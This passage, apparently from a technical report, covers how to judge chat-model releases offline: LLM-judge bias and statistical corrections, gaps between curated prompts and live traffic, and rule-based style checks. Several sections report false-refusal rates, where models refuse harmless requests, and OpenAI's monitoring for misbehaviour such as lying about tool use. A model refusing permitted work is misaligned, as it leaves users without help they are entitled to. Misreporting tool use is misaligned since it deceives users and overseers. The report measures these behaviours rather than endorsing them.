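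| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Such agreement is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers, perhaps because GPT-2's failures were easy to recognise, which makes the judges' performance look even worse. Both judges are small and dated, so the correlations are weak evidence about current leading models. But judges that aren't small can also be repeatable without being accurate. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of 0.988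 despite its strong order preference.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance recommends checking that the judge gives stable scores on repeated runs, comparing it with human experts using a chance-corrected statistic, and using several judges. Separate judges can each score one criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score, and at least two different models should score the same output.

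Measuring how many bad answers a judge catches matters most when good answers are common. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges and found that they accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. On a set where 90% of answers are correct, such a judge would agree with experts about 89% of the time while missing most of the incorrect answers.

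Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either one's correlation with people, so some of their agreement was shared error. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. In the Singapore project, a correction based on a few human labels worked better than every method tested for combining judges' votes.

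### When an error cancels

A judge error that is the same for both models cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) similarly point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a bias that is constant across models does not change their ranking. If the error differs between the models, that difference stays in the comparison.

A judge that agrees closely with annotators can still misestimate a model's score. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge matches the true labels on a share $r$ of answers, its error can be as large as $1-r$ in either direction. With 95% agreement on each of two models, it could score one model five points too high and the other five points too low, so the developer could be sure of the ranking only if the scores differed by more than ten points. Agreement figures alone can't rule out this worst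 case.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the corrected rate

To correct a pass rate, a developer needs two figures for the judge, measured against human labels:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes.
- *Specificity* is the share of bad answers that the judge fails.

"Good" here means that the people supplying the labels would pass the answer. Let $T$ be the true share of good answers and $O$ the share that the judge passes. The judge passes some good answers correctly and some bad ones by mistake, so

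$$O = \text{sens} \times T + (1 - \text{spec}) \times (1 - T).$$

Collecting the terms in $T$ gives

$$O = (\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)\,T + (1 - \text{spec}),$$

and solving for $T$ gives the corrected rate:

$$T = \frac{O + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The formula also works for win rates if "good" is replaced with "people prefer the new version's answer".

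If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for two models, the raw gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by $\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1$. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true lead of five points is measured as three, but the same model still leads.

The direction can change when the error rates differ. Suppose the judge passes 76% of model A's answers and 80% of model B's. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and only 0.5 for B, perhaps because B's bad answers are more fluent. The corrected rates are

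$$T_A = \frac{0.76 + 0.7 - 1}{0.9 + 0.7 - 1} = \frac{0.46}{0.6} = 76.7\%, \qquad T_B = \frac{0.80 + 0.5 - 1}{0.9 + 0.5 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.4} = 75\%.$$

So A is slightly better, although B had a four-point lead in the raw scores. Counting 1,000 answers from each model shows where that lead came from:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 767 | 750 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 690 | 675 |
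| Bad answers that the judge passes | 70 | 125 |
| Total passed | 760 | 800 |

Correcting both models' scores with judge error rates measured only on model A can make the comparison worse. Applied to B, those rates give $(0.80 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 83.3\%$, which increases B's false lead from four points to almost seven.

The formula also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by a number smaller than one. Suppose annotators label 200 answers from each model, sampled randomly and independently, and the judge scores as many more as the developer likes. The 95% margin of error on the corrected difference between A and B is then about ±15 points, so a lead of 1.7 points can't be distinguished from chance. Comparing the annotators' pass rates on the same answers, without the judge, would give a margin of about ±8 points.

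Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge score is more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested against users' votes on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

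With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena were all biased. The correction, using a tenth of the votes, brought the average error close to zero, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide for comparing two successive versions of a product.

### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more efficiently. The judge scores a large set of answers, people label a small random sample of answers from the same model, and the judge scores that sample too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as the judge's average score on the large set minus its average error on the labelled sample.

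In the model B example, the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Of 200 labelled answers, the judge passes 160 and the annotators pass 150, so the judge's pass rate is five points too high. The corrected estimate is $80 - 5 = 75\%$. The developer does not need to work out sensitivity or specificity.

In its basic form, the method can be less precise than human labels alone, because a poor judge adds noise. A refined version weights the judge's scores by how closely they track the labels. If the scores are uninformative, their weight falls to zero and the estimate is the annotators' average. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than that average. In the example of A and B, the refined version reduces the margin on the difference from about 8 points to about 7.

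That gain is small for a reason that Dorner and colleagues make exact. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, however many answers the judge scores. For model A, $\rho^2$ is about 0.35, so 200 labels do the work of at most 309. For model B, where the judge misses half the bad answers, they do the work of at most 246.

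Dorner and colleagues also prove that if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and each human label counts as at most two. A developer who wants the precision of 1,000 human labels then still has to collect at least 500. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below this limit except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

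The theorem assumes that the labelled answers are a plain random sample, and its condition fails where judging is much easier than answering. That may be true of checking whether a reply broke a written instruction, but probably not of telling whether a user was satisfied. On Trendyol's shopping assistant, the best judge's rate of agreement with shoppers was slightly lower than the share of shoppers who were satisfied, so the theorem's limit applies. The published rates imply a $\rho^2$ of about 0.07 for that judge, so adding its verdicts to 1,000 shopper ratings would improve precision about as much as collecting 80 more ratings.

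### Choosing between the two corrections

The two methods fail under different conditions. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled answers as on the rest, and Lee and colleagues show that its estimates are wrong when the share of good answers differs between the two sets. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half the labelled answers are good. The judge passes 60% of them, which is ten points too many. If 80% of the unlabelled answers are good, it passes 78% of those. Subtracting ten points gives 68%, which is 12 points too low, whereas the sensitivity formula gives the correct 80%.

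A developer who labelled a batch of unusually difficult conversations last spring would therefore be safer with the formula, provided that the judge's error rates haven't changed. But those rates can also depend on which model is being judged. Fiedler (2026) found this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The questions have known answers, so Fiedler could compare each method's estimate with the true difference between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large as the judge.

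| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead with confidence, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake larger. Only prediction-powered inference identified the better model with confidence, and it still overstated that model's lead.

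The mathematics questions are closer to a comparison between successive versions, because the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. The judge's error rates didn't differ significantly between the two models, but its raw verdicts still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference estimated the difference at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9, so it correctly found no clear difference.

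Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and stating whether the models share a calibration. If the figures are poor or differ between models, the developer should weaken the claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better result. Such reporting is uncommon. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation systems treat the judge's output as true or rely on rough fixes such as averaging over several prompts.

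Developers also need to record how they chose the answers to label, because most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the choice doesn't depend on earlier results. Sending annotators the pairs on which the judge seems least certain may violate this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

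### Whose verdict the correction recovers

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators supplied the labels, the corrected result estimates how often annotators would pass the model's answers on the sampled prompts. Suppose annotators would pass 75% of a version's answers but only 60% of users would be satisfied with them. A perfect correction would still give 75%, because it removes only the judge's errors in predicting the annotators' labels. It doesn't correct for differences between annotators' labels and users' satisfaction, or between the sampled prompts and live traffic.

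The same arithmetic estimates user satisfaction if users supply the labels. Lee and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena came close to this, because the voters had typed the questions themselves. In a product, the labels would have to come from a random sample of users, since those who choose to press a thumbs button are unlikely to be typical.

Before a release, the developer has users' ratings of the old version but none of the new one. Using the old ratings to correct both scores assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both versions, an assumption that failed in the biology test. To avoid relying on it, the developer could invite a few hundred randomly chosen users to try the candidate and rate their own conversations, or could calibrate the offline score against the results of earlier A/B tests.

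## How curated internal prompts differ from live traffic

Premise 3 is that if a model improves on the curated set, it also improves on live traffic. For this to hold, the set must include the kinds of prompt on which the two versions differ, in roughly the same proportions as live traffic. Otherwise, even a judge whose scores matched users' opinions of every reply could pick the wrong version.

### What each step of curation changes

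To build the prompt set for its social chat model, Meta filtered conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and then applied quotas. At least 10% of the prompts had to be first turns, and no character could supply more than 3%. There are good reasons for all these steps, but each one makes the set less like live traffic.

The privacy filter removes conversations with identifying details. People give such details when they talk about their own lives, so the filtered set probably has too few personal conversations. The safety filter probably removes some harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A cautious model is most likely to refuse those prompts, so the filtered set may understate how often models refuse harmless requests (*false refusals*).

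Removing near-duplicates from a prompt set changes how much each kind of prompt counts toward the score. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. In 3% of them, the user sent only a single greeting. Removing near-duplicates might reduce those 3,000 conversations to a few dozen. Testing a model doesn't require 3,000 greetings, but if a new version starts answering greetings with lectures, 3% of conversations get worse while the score on the deduplicated set hardly changes.

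The cap on characters has a similar effect. If one character accounts for 15% of live prompts and the cap cuts this to 3% of the curated set, a fault that affects only that character counts a fifth as much in the score as in live traffic.

The minimum for first turns can make the set more useful, because every user sees a first reply but only the keenest reach a fortieth. In a conversation where the user sends 40 messages, only one (2.5%) is a first turn, so the quota would quadruple the weight of first turns. Heavy users also dominate a random sample of messages, so a developer measuring the average user's satisfaction should sample users first and then pick a conversation from each.

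Internal chats also differ from live traffic in purpose. Meta's internal users and domain experts held mildly adversarial conversations to test whether the model would follow a character's instructions, whereas most live users presumably want the character to work.

### False refusals on both sets

False refusal is the only trait that Meta's judges scored on both internal and user traffic, so it offers the cleanest comparison. According to the discussion in Meta's paper, the rate ended at around 20% on internal traffic and under 5% on user traffic. The results table in the same paper gives very different figures:

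| Version | False refusals, internal traffic | False refusals, user traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19.8% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 16.8% | 30.7% |
| 11 | 17.7% | 28.5% |
| 12 | 15.5% | 26.5% |
| 13 | 19.1% | 19.3% |
| 14 | 13.0% | 14.9% |
| 15 | 14.6% | 20.4% |

Here the rate is higher on user traffic for every version. The table is more likely to be right, because the discussion assigns several percentage changes to the wrong measures. In the discussion, instruction violations fall by 39.9%, from about 27% to 16%, on a broader evaluation set. In the table, 39.9% is the fall in the share of replies containing an emoji, from 27.8% to 16.7%. The only series for instruction violations matches the one from interactive internal chats and ends at 5.8% with version 8. So the 16% figure is probably a mistake and is poor evidence that a broader set gave a worse result.

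False refusal rates on the two sets also sometimes moved in opposite directions. From version 12 to version 13, the rate rose by 3.6 points on internal traffic and fell by 7.2 points on user traffic. A developer who looked only at the internal set would have concluded that the new version refused harmless requests more often, when it apparently refused users less often. The rates moved in opposite directions on one other update out of six, from version 10 to version 11, but those changes were small enough to be noise. Meta gives no margins of error for these rates. It also periodically refreshed the prompts behind its win rates, and if it did the same here, new prompts may explain part of the changes.

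### How the mix can reverse a result

Of two versions of a model, one can do better on internal prompts and the other on live traffic, even when all the prompts are genuine and graded without error. In an invented example, borderline prompts are harmless but sound risky, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a laptop. The old version refuses 40% of borderline prompts and 2% of ordinary ones, while the new version refuses 20% and 4%. Testers like borderline prompts, which make up 45% of the internal set but only 5% of live traffic. The new version therefore refuses fewer prompts than the old one on the internal set (11.2% against 19.1%) but more on live traffic (4.8% against 3.9%).

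| | Borderline prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused | Rate on internal set | Rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 2% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| New version | 20% | 4% | 11.2% | 4.8% |

The new version cuts refusals by two fifths on the internal set but raises them by almost a quarter among users. It lowers the refusal rate on borderline prompts by ten times as much as it raises the rate on ordinary ones, so it refuses less overall only if borderline prompts make up more than about 9% of the total.

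A reversal like this can happen only if the new version does better on one kind of prompt and worse on another, because a version that did better on both would win with any mix. Reporting a separate score for each kind of prompt would reveal the risk before anyone knew the proportions in live traffic.

### Reweighting the set

A developer who knows the live proportions can correct for the mix. If $p_g$ is the share of live traffic in category $g$, and $r_g$ is the refusal rate measured for that category on the curated set, the estimated live rate is

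$$\sum_g p_g\, r_g.$$

For the old version, that is $0.05 \times 40\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 3.9\%$. Weighting each prompt by its category's share of live traffic divided by that category's share of the set gives the same result. Each borderline prompt then has a weight of $0.05/0.45 = 0.11$, and each ordinary prompt has a weight of $0.95/0.55 = 1.73$.

Reweighting works only if prompts in the same category get similar results in the internal sample and in live traffic. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) call this condition "no concept drift" in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires ratings to follow the same pattern in the sample and in deployment when the recorded features of the content and the rater are the same. Suppose the old version refuses 2% of testers' ordinary prompts but 6% of users', because users write less clearly. Its true live refusal rate is then 7.7%, but reweighting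 still gives 3.9%. Finer categories may help, but only if they capture what makes users' prompts different.

Reweighting also fails when a category is missing. If the privacy filter has removed every conversation about a user's medical records, no weighting of the remaining prompts can represent them. When a category is rare in the set, the estimate becomes unstable. The standard error of the reweighted rate rises from about 0.6 percentage points with 550 ordinary prompts out of 1,000 to about 3 points with only 20, which is nearly as large as the rate itself. Guerdan and colleagues warn that this problem is especially serious for text, which can differ in so many ways that some kinds of live prompt will have few close matches in the sample.

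Their remedy combines reweighting with a model that predicts human ratings, partly from an LLM judge's scores:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat\mu_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} w_j\,(Y_j-\hat\mu_j).$$

The first term is the average predicted rating $\hat\mu_i$ over $N_t$ live cases. The second is the average gap between the human rating $Y_j$ and the prediction over $N_s$ labelled cases, weighted by $w_j$ to make those cases resemble live traffic. The basic version of prediction-powered inference is similar but weights all labelled cases equally.

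Suppose an LLM judge predicts that 70% of replies to live prompts would satisfy users. On the internal set, its predictions are 10 percentage points too high for ordinary prompts and correct for borderline ones. Ordinary prompts make up 55% of that set, so the average error is 5.5 points and the unweighted correction gives 64.5%. Ordinary prompts make up 95% of live traffic, so the average error there is 9.5 points and the weighted correction gives the correct figure of 60.5%.

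The method is called doubly robust because it works if either its predictions or its weights are accurate. The weights are used to correct errors in the predictions, so they matter little when those errors are small. Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic ratings, and its intervals remained valid under stronger sampling bias than those of existing methods. But it assumes no concept drift, so it can't correct for differences between testers and users that the recorded features don't capture.

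### A test against live rates

OpenAI has tested premise 3 more directly, although it measured misbehaviour rather than satisfaction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts from representative prompts with forecasts from difficult ones. For the representative forecasts, they proceeded as follows:

1. Sample user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and delete everything after the chosen message.
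2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Have an LLM judge check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.
4. After release, run the same judge on live traffic and compare the rates.

The difficult prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had chosen them because they had led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases and both methods gave a forecast. The representative prompts predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the difficult ones in 7, about as many as guessing would. Thirteen cases are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the result suggests that a set built around past failures may not reliably predict live changes.

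Representative prompts did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that rates of misbehaviour would not change. For GPT-5.4, they gave the better estimate for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their average score was no better. They were more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better estimate in 8 of 11 cases.

Much of the remaining error came from the test system, which didn't fully reproduce the product, rather than from the choice of prompts. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment, the resulting rates still differed from the live ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even with a representative set of prompts, a developer therefore needs to run the candidate model with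 the same tools and settings that users will have.

Even the representative sample excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If people want different things from the assistant in those conversations, sampling uniformly from the rest of the traffic won't reveal it.

### How sets age

A prompt set that once matched live traffic can stop doing so as users, products and models change. Meta's reward models show how poorly old preference data can transfer to new data. Meta trained four in succession, adding a new batch of annotators' choices each time. The table shows how often each model predicted the annotators' choice on "static" data, where annotators read finished conversations, and on "interactive" data, where they held the conversations themselves.

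| Latest batch used in training | Tested on September 2024 | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

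Accuracy was mostly between 55% and 60% on later static batches and close to the 50% expected from guessing on later interactive ones. Differences between batches, such as the model versions that wrote the replies or the people who judged them, are a more likely cause than gradual ageing, because the September model did as badly on October's data as on December's. A change in instructions is also less likely, because Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant. Good accuracy on one batch was a poor predictor of accuracy on the next until the team had added some of the new data to the training set.

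Prompts can also become outdated because an older model wrote the earlier turns. In a live test, Meta compared two models trained from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The model trained on the latest traffic had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This test was about training, but an evaluation set has the same weakness if its conversations contain replies that the current model would no longer give.

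The age of prompts may matter less than who wrote them. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts from WildChat using MAUVE, where a lower score means two collections of text are less similar. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, while prompts from different regions scored 0.05.

They then trained small models on one group's prompts and compared them with models trained on the prompts of the group being tested, using GPT-4o as the judge. When the groups differed in how early or how heavily they had used the service, the model trained on the other group's prompts lost 88% of comparisons on average. The effect would probably be smaller for large assistants, which train on much broader data. But a developer's staff and contractors are still a different group from its users, even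 if the developer refreshes their prompts every month.

Sheahan and Carroll's results also suggest that old prompts can remain useful where the way people use the product hasn't changed much. They had recent OpenAI models answer WildChat prompts that were two to three years old. On average, the resulting failure rates were within a factor of about three of the live rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure tied to *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Few people used chat models that way when WildChat was collected.

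Sometimes the prompts stay relevant but become too easy. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explains that its recent models scored nearly perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content. The set could no longer show small improvements, so OpenAI built a harder one.

### Why choose unrepresentative prompts

Representative prompts are an inefficient way to compare two similar models. If the models reply equally well to 95% of live prompts, a random sample of 100 contains about five on which one does better. A developer can grade only a limited number of replies and may learn more from prompts chosen to reveal differences.

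Li and colleagues tested this at Meta with their classifier, which predicts whether a user will soon return. An LLM judge read complete logged conversations and looked for turns where the next reply could materially change the user's progress and where a weaker and a stronger assistant would probably respond differently. Greetings scored low, while turns that required planning or repairing a misunderstanding scored high. The team cut each conversation at its highest-scoring turn and ranked the conversations by the number and importance of their high-scoring turns.

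They then compared the top-ranked prompts with random ones from the same pool of 5,000, using each set to forecast the results of 130 comparisons from six live experiments. They scored the forecasts by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed effects and false alarms.

| Number of prompts | F1, top-ranked prompts | F1, random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.3 | 32.4 |
| 250 | 70.2 | 49.5 |
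| 500 | 74.7 | 59.5 |
| 1,000 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| 2,000 | 79.0 | 72.3 |
| 5,000 | 77.6 | 77.6 |

Top-ranked prompts had a large advantage over random ones in small sets, but necessarily none at 5,000, where both methods used the whole pool. The advantage shrank unevenly, and 1,000 top-ranked prompts did worse than 500, so some of the variation is probably noise. The random prompts came from a pool that the team had already cleaned and balanced, so the comparison isn't with raw traffic.

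OpenAI, by contrast, found that difficult prompts predicted the direction of change about as well as guessing. The results may differ because the two companies chose prompts differently. Li and colleagues looked for turns on which assistants in general would differ, while OpenAI's difficult prompts were ones on which its own earlier models had failed. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI describes a similar set and warns that error rates on it don't represent average traffic.

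Choosing prompts by past failure favours the new model. Suppose two equally good versions each fail at random on 10% of replies. If a developer collects 100 prompts on which the old version failed and runs the new version on them, the new version will fail on only about 10. Having the old version answer again removes this advantage, because it will also fail on about 10. Reusing its original answers would be a mistake here, though it is usually a sensible way to compare versions under a new judge. If the old version has lasting weaknesses, the comparison will be biased even after a rerun, because the set will contain many prompts that expose those weaknesses and few that expose the new version's.

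Rare failures are another reason to keep difficult sets. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its representative samples could measure rates only down to about one in 200,000 messages. To find rarer failures, developers have to look for prompts likely to cause them. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could oversample risky prompts and then correct for the bias.

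### Simulating what the user writes next

A fixed prompt can't show whether a reply, such as a clarifying question, leads to a better conversation. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model play the user and continue each conversation, and averaged the classifier's scores over the replies. With the top 1,000 prompts, F1 changed as follows:

| Simulated user turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
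| F1 | 68.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 81.9 | 81.2 | 76.2 |

Most of the gain came from the first simulated turn, and the benefit had shrunk by the eighth. One likely reason is that the simulated user drifts further from what a real user would write. Longer conversations also exceeded the classifier's length limit more often and were left out of the scoring.

For the same number of scored replies, following fewer conversations for more turns gave a higher F1 than adding prompts. F1 was 79.8 for 250 conversations followed for three turns, compared with 68.2 for 1,000 single replies. Even 5,000 single replies gave only 77.6.

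These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because the team chose the best settings on the same experiments it used to score them. On a broader group of 11 experiments, three simulated turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, but resampling whole experiments gave a range of −6.7 to +23.7. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. It was counting faults in individual replies, which may depend less on what happens later than a user's decision to return does.

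Better prompts and simulated turns can't correct for a scorer that misjudges the models. In a later batch of five experiments, Li and colleagues' uncalibrated classifier made no correct calls on the full set, on the top 1,000 prompts, or with simulated turns. It made 22 wrong-direction calls on the full set, 3 on the top 1,000 prompts, and 7 with simulated turns. The number fell on the top 1,000 prompts mainly because the classifier made far fewer confident calls.

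## Rule-based checks on user traffic

An LLM judge can make mistakes about replies to any set of prompts, so many developers also run rule-based checks, which always give the same result for the same text. Nie and colleagues define their style checks as functions of the conversation and the reply, though most use only the reply. Some return yes or no, such as a check for the phrase "I feel like", and others return a number, such as a count of emojis.

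### Three checks written out

These examples use invented thresholds and phrases. The simplest check measures length:

```
function reply_length(reply):
    return count_tokens(reply)
```

A wall-of-text check looks for a long stretch of writing without a line break, which is hard to read on a phone:

```
function wall_of_text(reply):
    for block in split_at_line_breaks(reply):
        if count_words(block) > 120:
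            return true
    return false
```

A stock-phrase check searches for expressions that the model overuses:

```
STOCK_PHRASES = ["omg", "mind blown", "i feel like"]

function has_stock_phrase(reply):
    text = lowercase(reply)
    for phrase in STOCK_PHRASES:
        if contains_whole_words(text, phrase):
            return true
    return false
```

The developer runs each function on replies from the old and new versions, then compares their average length or the share of replies flagged. Small details affect the result. For example, the stock-phrase check flags "I feel like pizza tonight", which may be a good reply to a question about dinner, and misses "mind-blown" because of the hyphen.

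### Loops, broken markdown and wrong languages

Models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes two forms. In a *tight loop*, the model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches the length limit. In a *soft loop*, it continues a list but gives the same answer in several entries.

A check can find tight loops by counting the different five-word sequences in a reply. A 500-word reply that repeats one ten-word phrase throughout has 496 five-word sequences but only 10 different ones, whereas in ordinary prose nearly all differ. This count can miss a soft loop, because the changing item numbers make each sequence look new. To catch one, the developer has to remove the numbers and compare the entries. Nie and colleagues used a cruder signal, the length of the reply in tokens, to find prompts that set off loops. A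 length limit alone would also flag a long story that the user asked for.

Broken markdown is easy to count. Bold text needs a pair of asterisks at each end, so an odd number of pairs usually means one is missing, and the user may see stray symbols. A similar count finds code blocks that never close.

A reply in the wrong language is easiest to spot when the two languages use different scripts. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's answers to English prompts. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

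Meta also tracks Hindi written in Latin letters, which counting characters can't distinguish from English. Detecting it requires a word list or a small language-identification model, and the model would no longer be a simple rule.

### Looking for frustration in users' messages

Rules can also check what users write. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, searches prompts for swearing, insults and complaints such as "so frustrating". The article describes source code that Anthropic leaked by accident. In *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*, Tangermann quotes Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, confirming that Anthropic puts the result on a dashboard and uses it as one sign of whether people are having a good experience.

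Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leaked code, told Scientific American that the pattern match costs practically nothing, while running a language model on all of Claude Code's traffic would be expensive. Kim sees the measure as a way to tell whether frustration rises or falls between releases.

Keyword tests can miss nearly all the frustration in a conversation log. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a keyword test that the researchers' company, Telepathy Labs, had deployed in a system for booking appointments and directing people to the right department. Three experts labelled 555 real conversations. The test caught only about 1% of the conversations that involved frustration. All of its flags were correct, but the published rates imply that it flagged just one of around 180 such conversations, so its perfect precision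 means little. GPT-4o, given instructions but no examples, caught 96%, and 74% of its flags were correct.

Most of the frustrated users didn't swear. Users' messages averaged about three tokens, and frustration often showed in context and repetition. One user could come only after 6 p.m. because of work, and the system offered the next free slot anyway. A rule that looks for repeated messages might catch some of these conversations, but someone who answers "no" to four appointment times in a row may simply be choosing one.

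A keyword test that misses most frustration can still compare two versions of a model if it misses the same share for both, but it needs much more traffic than a test that catches every case. Suppose a new version reduces the share of frustrating conversations from 20% to 18%. A test that catches 1% of them would flag 0.20% of conversations with the old version and 0.18% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a developer would need about 740,000 conversations from each version, compared with about 6,000 if the test caught every case. A large product has enough traffic, but the share missed may differ between versions. For example, people may swear less at a friendlier model even if it is no more helpful.

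Keyword matches are more dependable for choosing which conversations to read. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) combined phrase matches with checks for rephrased requests, near-duplicate replies, requests for a human and repeated tool calls. None of these needs a language model. Three experts read 100 conversations chosen this way, 100 chosen at random and 100 with at least ten user messages. They looked for enough evidence to suggest a way of improving the assistant, and found it in 82% of the conversations chosen by the checks, 74% of the long ones and 54% of the random ones.

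Chen and colleagues say their signals aren't quality scores, because a terse reply can suit an expert but frustrate a beginner. Their conversations also came from a benchmark with simulated users, who may thank the assistant or give up less often than real people.

### Which checks Meta ran on which prompts

The caption to Meta's chart of reply characteristics gives a simple division of labour, with LLM judges on internal annotated traffic and rule-based methods on user traffic. The table that defines the measures gives a different picture:

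| | Internal prompts | Prompts from user traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Contains a list; contains an emoji; matches a template | Average length; wall of text |
| LLM judge | Positive sentiment; instruction violation; cooperation; preachy tone; absence of preachy tone; false refusal | False refusal |

Only two of the five rule-based checks ran on user traffic. The emoji and list counts describe replies to internal prompts, but a reader relying on the caption would think they describe replies to users' prompts.

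For each version, Nie and colleagues sampled prompts from user traffic and had the new model reply to them. No user received those replies, so the checks on them couldn't show how users reacted. The checks could also miss faults that arise only in the live product, such as those caused by Anthropic's misconfigured servers. To catch those, a developer has to check the replies that users receive. An automatic count can do this without an engineer reading private conversations. Anthropic's privacy controls had made it harder for engineers to investigate the complaints.

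### Where rules have the advantage

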